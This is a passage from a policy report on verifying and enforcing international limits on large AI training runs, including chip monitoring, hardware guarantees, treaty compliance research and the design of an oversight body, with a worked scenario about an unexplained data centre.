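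Monitoring electricity use has similar limits. The transmission lines that supply a very large data centre are visible even in public satellite images, but aluminium smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power. Members can therefore use a heavy load to decide where to look more closely. Scher and colleagues do not rely on this method for sites with 1,000 chips or fewer.

Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, break into computer systems and recruit people. These methods might reveal what a developer is training and why, which photographs cannot show. States already use them, but it is hard to predict how well they would work against a well-guarded project. The draft by Scher and colleagues would encourage, but not require, members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member states and share what they find.

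Whistleblowers might reveal the same things. A large AI project involves many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting builders and suppliers. The full whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues propose would need the host state's cooperation, because staff would regularly meet inspectors in person. Without that cooperation, members could still offer sources a secure way to report, and asylum for themselves and their families. A 1992 US law similarly offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists and other high-technology specialists from the former Soviet Union. However, as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

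Developers in the host state may also rent chips in member states. Members can monitor that work under their own laws, but they learn nothing from it about the data centre in the host's territory.

### What members can learn only with consent

If the state decided to admit inspectors, the simplest inspections could begin almost immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think this needs no new technology, but they expect most other verification methods to need years of research.

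Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to find out what the chips are doing. Each layer would in principle cover all four tasks by itself, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | What it could establish | How ready it is | Use in a state that admits no inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data the chips have used | Not yet secure enough for use between rival states | Only if the supplier has built them in |
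| Devices that tap the network between chips | Whether the data exchanged match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | None |
| Sensors that measure power, heat and similar signals | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Unsolved technical problems, and millions of sensors for full precision | None |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Could start soon | A weaker version, run from abroad |
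| Interviews with staff | Any kind of violation, if staff cannot keep up a false account | Could start soon | Only with people who have left the country |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Already in use | Possible, with uncertain results |

The developer would also declare what it had trained, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on secure chips to see whether they got nearly the same result. The sensors would help them estimate whether the declared work accounted for everything the monitored chips had done.

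Small gaps in accounting matter more at large sites. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 per cent of a site's computing over 30 days. At a site with 2,000 chips, the missing 5 per cent is at most about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^24 FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, it is up to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for six training runs over the limit.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler check that does not require seeing the developer's code. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and severely limit the data passing between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building to install the limits and check that they stayed in place.

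A host state might accept less than full inspection. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the plants. Similar monitoring around a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think this would provide clues, but not reasonable assurance that no banned training was taking place.

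### Evaluating a state from all available information

The IAEA combines many kinds of evidence about a state, and an AI body could do the same. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the Agency's tools and groups its information into three streams: what the state provides, what inspectors collect, and what comes from open sources, databases and other states. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Information in one stream may expose an error or false declaration in another by contradicting it.

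The open-source part relies on a database that gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks it by relevance, and analysts correct the mistakes. Krawec considers a public database of this kind one of the easiest tools to copy for AI. Independent researchers could build it without government permission.

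An AI oversight body would have no inspection results for a non-member, and probably no declarations. It would rely mainly on open sources and have little to check them against. Members could fill part of this gap with their own export records. Krawec thinks full hardware inventories are unlikely soon because they need an authority that can compel companies to report, but members already have that authority over their own exporters.

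Suppose exporters have delivered 30,000 chips to the host, while satellite images and power data suggest that its known sites hold about 20,000. The other 10,000 or so could be in a secret data centre, but they could also be in storage, broken, resold abroad or spread among universities. The body could not accuse the host of anything on this evidence, but it could ask where the chips are and publish its estimate with the uncertainty stated. The host might answer, especially if the explanation were innocent.

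### Chips with built-in guarantees

Members might also enforce limits inside the host's territory through the chips' hardware. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on the idea, discusses flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip and control or record some of what the chip did, inside an enclosure that would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The processor might confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit, or block the chip from joining a larger cluster. If every supplier fitted these processors, a host could get new chips only by accepting the limits, even if it never joined the treaty.

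The host would need some assurance that the processor was not a tool for spying or sabotage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design it together. They also suggest a device with two processors, one from each of two rival blocs, that would work only when both gave the same output. A third country could trust this device if it believed the blocs were not colluding. The two-processor design would reassure many buyers, but probably not a state under pressure from a coalition of both blocs.

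Members would need to know that nobody had compromised the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices very closely, for example one in a thousand. At that rate, if a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 it would be over 99 per cent, but with 100 only about 10 per cent. Sampling is much better at catching a large scheme than a small one, and Aarne and Petrie would combine it with on-site staff, cameras and separate testing of every processor.

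The power to disable chips could be abused. The chips in the host's data centre might also serve hospitals and schools, and a foreign government could threaten to switch them all off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a version in which outsiders can see the licences that keep chips running but cannot refuse them. The host would find that easier to accept, but members could not use it to stop a training run.

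Scher and Thiergart think one version of the technology could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. But someone would have to install it on the chips, and a state that admits no inspectors is unlikely to allow that. Its unmodified chips would keep working until they wore out or became obsolete, typically within a few years.

### The main gaps in the evidence

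Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips. Sales records show where many of them first went, but the records become less reliable as owners resell or move the chips. The longer members wait to start counting, the more chips they will have to trace.

A state that makes its own chips, as China does, is harder still to assess, because members cannot demand sales records from its factories. They could estimate production from the size of the factories and from imports of key parts, such as the fast memory that AI chips need. Two or three companies dominate the supply of that memory. Suppliers outside the agreement would also have no reason to build guarantees into their chips.

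A large training run may not need a large building if its computing is spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, perhaps with around 5,000 chips. Satellite images would then be less useful, but chip records and whistleblowers could still reveal the project. It is hard to say how widely training runs will be spread, because that depends on research still under way.

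### Suspicion, proof and the ability to stop the work

Members could often find grounds for suspicion in a large new data centre, or in chip deliveries that known sites do not account for. Suspicion may be enough for them to stop selling chips to the state, which the law lets them do without proving a breach.

Persuading other governments that the state is training a large model would be harder. Anyone can examine satellite images, and members could let outside experts check their sales records, but this evidence shows only that the state could train such a model. Evidence that it is doing so would probably come from an intelligence agency or an insider. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence harder to verify, and agencies may refuse to reveal how they obtained it. A government that distrusts the accuser could reasonably remain unconvinced.

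A state that never agreed to admit inspectors may refuse them simply to protect military or commercial secrets, so its refusal would not prove that it is developing AI.

Even convincing proof might come too late to stop a training run. If the findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then pressing for closer checks or a temporary pause, and only later imposing partial penalties. These steps could easily take weeks, while 100,000 H100s would need only 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Members would have more time if they acted while the data centre was being built, since construction takes much longer. At that stage, however, they could show only what the site would be able to do. Guarantees built into chips could block a forbidden run automatically, but only on chips that had them.

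## Which design choices affect compliance

An AI body would need fewer inspectors and penalties if most governments kept their promises anyway. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about why states comply with treaties, and the answer affects almost every choice the body's founders would make.

### Why states keep their promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally try to keep the treaties they join. They reason that a treaty already reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it. Once it is in force, officials save effort by following it, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade the others. They admit that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics, but say the same of the rival view that states keep treaties only when it suits them.

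Some scholars think few treaty breaches are deliberate. Some breaches result from unclear wording. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, so it was debatable whether they broke the rule. Other breaches occur because governments lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the rest were developing countries without the expertise to collect the figures. Changing an industry also takes years, so a state that is on course to comply can look like a violator. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and openness achieve more than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

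In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agree that states usually comply with treaties, but they think this is because most treaties ask for little. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it already stood. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Because these agreements required so little change, neither side needed much threat of punishment to comply.

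Deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a time. The threat of abandoning it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of abandoning it permanently cannot deter cheating on one that cuts them by more than about 37 per cent.

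In such models, a state is deterred from cheating only if it would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating. Suppose a state gains *b* from cooperation in each period and *g* once by cheating, and values each period at 95 per cent of the one before. It loses about 1.85*b* if cooperation stops for two periods, and 19*b* if it stops for ever. If *g* is more than 19 times *b*, even the permanent loss of cooperation will not deter it. A government that expected one training run to give it a permanent lead over its rivals might expect *g* to be far higher than that, and might also expect to be too strong to punish afterwards.

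Oil tanker rules give each side some support. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could check a ship's equipment certificate and detain a ship that lacked one, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. An AI body could copy both features by writing rules about equipment, such as registered chips, which inspectors can check more easily than what a model can do.

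The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution fits the Chayes account badly. Its wording was clear and governments had enough time to meet their targets, but some still missed them. Statistical tests found no sign that states with more political capacity complied better.

### The problem of who joins

High compliance may also reflect which states joined. Suppose 60 of 100 states would follow a rule with or without a treaty. If 55 of them join, along with five of the other 40, compliance will be 92 per cent among members and 12.5 per cent among non-members, even if the treaty hasn't changed any state's behaviour.

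In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) tested whether a legal commitment itself changes what states do, using a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the rule imposed restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other states. But about four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. After adjusting for influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal policies, she concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

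Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promise later. A government may reform early because it plans to sign, so the treaty is partly responsible for the early change. Simmons had previously estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's figure was 13. Most of that gap came from technical choices, such as how each model handled time. In von Stein's model, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points for countries one year after their last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar non-signatories, their result was close to the original 27.

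Their reply is fairly convincing about the size of the correction. But a currency rule is very different from a limit on a technology with military uses, and the record of treaties overall is less encouraging. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, research by Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had often fallen short of their aims except in trade and finance, and that enforcement was the main feature drafters could change to improve the results.

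Trade agreements may achieve better compliance because their rules rest on reciprocity. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts them with disarmament agreements, where every state has an interest in each of the others keeping its promise, so independent inspection matters more. AI limits are closer to disarmament, because if one member trains a dangerous model, the others gain no safety by training one too.

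Each school seems to be right about a different kind of government. Technical help would make compliance much easier for a poor state with no AI regulator, but it would do very little to stop a government from hiding a military project. The first states to join an AI body would probably be those that already wanted to regulate AI, so good compliance among them would be weak evidence that a reluctant state would comply.

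### Mandate, membership and entry into force

A narrow mandate gives governments fewer reasons to refuse. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 states joined, but France and China did not, and both went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

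An AI body that covered only the largest training runs would suit the United States and China better than a broad one. States that might host such runs would know which sites the rules covered, though they might build just below the threshold. Most other states would give up nothing, but they might see little benefit. In IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff complains that September's Security Council meeting ignored AI's effects on jobs and inequality. Many governments without a frontier industry probably agree with her.

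The founders of an AI oversight body could admit every state at once or start with a few. Large memberships often produce shallow rules. Governments around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased. Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules. Membership of the world trade system grew in a similar way. In 1947, 23 countries founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, and later applicants had to negotiate their entry. China applied in 1986 and joined the WTO in 2001.

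Staged membership lets the founders set stricter rules, but later members may resent rules they had no part in writing. Possible hosts would feel the most pressure to join if their chip suppliers were among the founders, and poorer states would have the least influence. The United States and China could found the body together, or stay out and weaken it. A small group might also speed up a wider negotiation. Trager and colleagues think it could serve as an outside option, because other governments would know the group could go ahead without them.

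Another solution is to admit all states and add duties in stages. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with a promise to cooperate on research. Two years later members agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it. Those five years were quick for diplomacy but would be slow for AI. Drafters can also give different members different duties. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that researchers expect this to bring national interests closer to the common interest.

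The founders also have to decide when the treaty takes effect. If particular states must ratify first, no government has to accept limits that its main rival escapes, but each of those states can then block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty is not in force after thirty years. Its preparatory commission has nonetheless built a monitoring network that detected all six North Korean tests. The IAEA's Statute required only 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five major states, and it took effect within a year.

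A threshold based on members' share of AI computing could have the same effect as naming a country. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it had tracked. If that share holds worldwide, a treaty that needed members with half the world's capacity to take effect could not start without the United States. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* weights a treaty's membership by its members' share of world economic output, so the biodiversity convention scores 0.71 without the United States. An AI body that weighted its membership by computing capacity would score about 0.25 if every state except the United States joined. A low threshold would let such a body start anyway, and possible hosts and smaller states could no longer use the absence of the two leading states as an excuse to wait.

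### Votes, triggers and penalties

If a body decides by consensus, one member can block any decision. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", according to IPS Journal. A country therefore needs one ally to block its own assessment.

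Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 states that would approve the panel's reports by a two-thirds vote and let dissenting states add footnotes. The General Assembly set up the panel without one, but a similar rule could help an oversight body publish findings that a powerful member disliked. The United States and China would probably want more than a footnote. Reserved seats like those on the IAEA's board would guarantee them a voice without a veto. Possible hosts might hope to earn such a seat as their industries grew, while most other states would prefer to elect the whole board.

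Whether an inspection goes ahead also depends on whether its supporters or its opponents have to collect the votes. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. If a 35-member board had 12 members in favour, 12 against and 11 abstaining, a request that needed a majority would fail, but it would succeed under the chemical weapons rule because opponents would need 27 votes to stop it.

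The founders might let technical staff open an inquiry without a vote, for example if a country had imported far more chips than its known sites could hold. Smaller members could then raise a case that the United States and China both preferred to ignore. But making inquiries easy to trigger may lead to more unfounded accusations, and the United States and China would have the most to fear from these because they have the most large sites. For a non-member host, a similar rule could set when the body asked for an explanation or referred the matter to the Security Council.

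Penalties can be automatic or left to the members' judgement. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block the verdict, and members authorised retaliation only once. Since 1995 the WTO has adopted verdicts unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Downs and colleagues believe that the deeper trade cuts of that period would have been impossible without this change. The snapback clause for Iran was based on the same idea. Even an automatic rule depends on working institutions, and the United States weakened those of the WTO by blocking appointments to its appeals body.

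Automatic penalties would probably deter possible hosts most, because these states need imported chips. The United States and China would be reluctant to accept penalties they could not stop. A poor state might be penalised because it lacked the staff to file a report, so the rules should give such states help and extra time before any penalty applies.

### Benefits, partial ties and ways out

A body can attract states by offering them benefits that outsiders cannot get. After the oil shock of 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Members must hold emergency stocks of oil, and in return they can count on the others in a shortage. An AI body could offer computing power, safety tools and early warnings about dangerous flaws. These would appeal most to states without a frontier industry, and possible hosts would value a secure supply of chips. The United States and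 China would give more than they received.

An oversight body would be unwise to withhold urgent warnings from non-members. For example, if a non-member's hospitals did not hear about a flaw in widely used software, criminals could take over the hospitals' computers and use them to attack members. The body could share such warnings with everyone and reserve chips and computing power for members.

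Non-members can also take part without accepting all the duties. The Council of Europe often uses "partial agreements", which only some of its members join, and "enlarged" ones also admit outside states. The United States joined one of these enlarged agreements, the anti-corruption group GRECO, in 2000 and let foreign experts evaluate its controls, although it is not a member of the Council of Europe and has never ratified the Council's criminal law convention on corruption.

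The United States and China might accept shared testing methods and incident reports for AI long before they accepted inspections. A state that might host data centers could open only the halls with imported chips to inspection, as India did with some of its reactors. Other states could send observers and learn with little commitment. However, states might settle permanently for partial participation. An end date for partial status would reduce that risk, although some states might leave instead of joining fully.

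Strict withdrawal rules make a promise more believable, but fewer states may be willing to make it. Under the Paris Agreement, a state could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal did not take effect until November 2020. The United States rejoined in 2021, and its second exit took only a year because the three-year period had already ended.

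The United States and China would probably insist on the right to withdraw quickly, since each would fear that the other was about to leave. Suppliers could hold a state that might host large computing sites to stricter terms by selling it chips on condition that inspectors keep some access even if it leaves the treaty. States without large sites would have little reason to object to either rule.

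### Money and staff

An AI oversight body's largest funders could put pressure on its staff. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but the organisation had already replaced him. An AI body could limit each member's share of the budget and require the votes of two-thirds of all members to remove its head.

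Lower limits on each member's contribution would protect the staff but leave other members with more to pay. The United States and China might contribute less to a body they could not influence, and most other states could not make up the difference. Possible hosts could pay more, since some of them are rich. They would also find it harder to dismiss an accusation if they had helped choose and fund independent staff.

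Independence from companies is harder to arrange because many of the experts work for them. Morse and colleagues wanted the UN panel to bar people with current ties to industry or government from its main expert committee, but to allow up to three industry-linked experts in each working group. An inspectorate could use a similar rule and make former employees wait before inspecting their old company. It would also have to protect trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for proprietary information.

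The table gives the likely effects of each choice.

| Design choice | Main trade-off | United States and China | Possible hosts | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Clear rules, but gaps | Easier to accept | Know which sites count | Lose nothing, gain little |
| Staged membership | Stricter rules, but less legitimacy | Could found it or ignore it | Under pressure if suppliers join | Little say at first |
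| Named states must ratify | No one-sided limits, but long delay | Can each block it | Can wait | Can wait |
| Majority votes with reserved seats | Faster decisions, but unequal power | Want a veto as well | May seek a seat | Prefer elections |
| Easy triggers | More cases, but more false alarms | Most exposed | Exposed if they build large sites | Can raise neglected cases |
| Automatic penalties | Certain, but blunt | Unlikely to accept | Strongest deterrent | Need help before penalties |
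| Members-only benefits | Reward joining, but may leave gaps in safety | Give more than they get | Want chips | Strongest attraction |
| Partial agreements | Some information, but less reason to join | Most realistic first step | Can open some sites | Cheap way to learn |
| Strict exit rules | Firmer promises, but fewer members | Want a quick exit | Bound through imported chips | Little affected |
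| Independent staff and funding | More trust, but higher costs | Lose influence | Harder to dismiss findings | May struggle to pay |

### Two designs and one unexplained site

These choices affect one another, so it helps to compare two complete designs. Suppose a state that has joined neither body builds a large data centre and refuses to explain its purpose. Satellite images and export records suggest that the site has 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 116 days.

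The first design is a universal body tied to the UN. Its 35-member board can refer the host to the Security Council by majority vote, and the Council then decides what to do. The second is a body of 30 states that control most of the supply of advanced chips. If the host does not explain the site within 30 days, members stop selling it chips and ban products that use models trained there. Only a vote by 23 of the 30 members can prevent this.

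| Time since the request | Universal body | Smaller body |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The director asks for an explanation | The director asks for an explanation |
| Day 30 | Talks continue | Chip sales stop and the product ban begins |
| Day 90 | The board votes to refer the host | The host looks for other suppliers |
| Day 116 | The training run could be finished | The training run could be finished |
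| Later | The Council orders an embargo or inspections, or does nothing | The host has trouble expanding the site |

The 90 days for the board's vote are optimistic, since the IAEA's board took almost fifteen months to report its 2025 finding on Iran. But the smaller body does not stop the run either, because the host already has the chips. It could prevent the host from expanding the site to 100,000 chips if nobody else sold chips to the host. Only a Council embargo would also bind suppliers outside the group.

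Either design might still work by persuading the host to explain the site at the start. Suppose secrecy is worth 10 to the host, and it would lose 50 under a Council embargo. The host thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the board will refer it and, if so, a 30 per cent chance that the Council will act. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.3 × 50, or 9, which is less than secrecy is worth, so it stays silent. It would lose only 15 under the smaller body's measures, but they are 90 per cent certain, so its expected loss is 13.5 and it explains the site. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows where each design is weak.

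| Situation | Expected cost under the universal body | Expected cost under the smaller body |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 13.5 |
| A permanent member will veto any action | 0 | 13.5 |
| The permanent members want an answer, so the Council is 80 per cent likely to act | 24 | 13.5 |
| An outside supplier replaces half of the host's losses | 9 | 6.75 |
| A permanent member will veto any action and replaces half of the losses | 0 | 6.75 |

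The host explains the site only where the cost is above 10. In the last case, neither design works. A host with Chinese support is roughly in this position if China can export enough chips and has not joined the smaller body. If the host were China, it could veto Council action and make some of its own chips. The United States could also use its veto, and a smaller body without the United States would have much less control over the chip supply. A state with no large site would not face this procedure, though it might lose a supplier if the product ban covered software it used.

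The host may also be innocent and protecting military secrets. The universal body's board could take this into account, though it might also excuse a friendly state. The smaller body would punish the host for its silence whatever the reason. It could reduce the harm by pausing only new chip deliveries at first and letting the host explain the site to technical staff in confidence.

The two designs could be combined. The smaller group would pause chip deliveries on day 30 and begin the product ban only if the universal body's board found the host's refusal unjustified. The ban would be based on a finding by a board that most of the world had helped elect, and it would not need the Council's approval. To block the finding, the host's allies would have to win a majority on the board.
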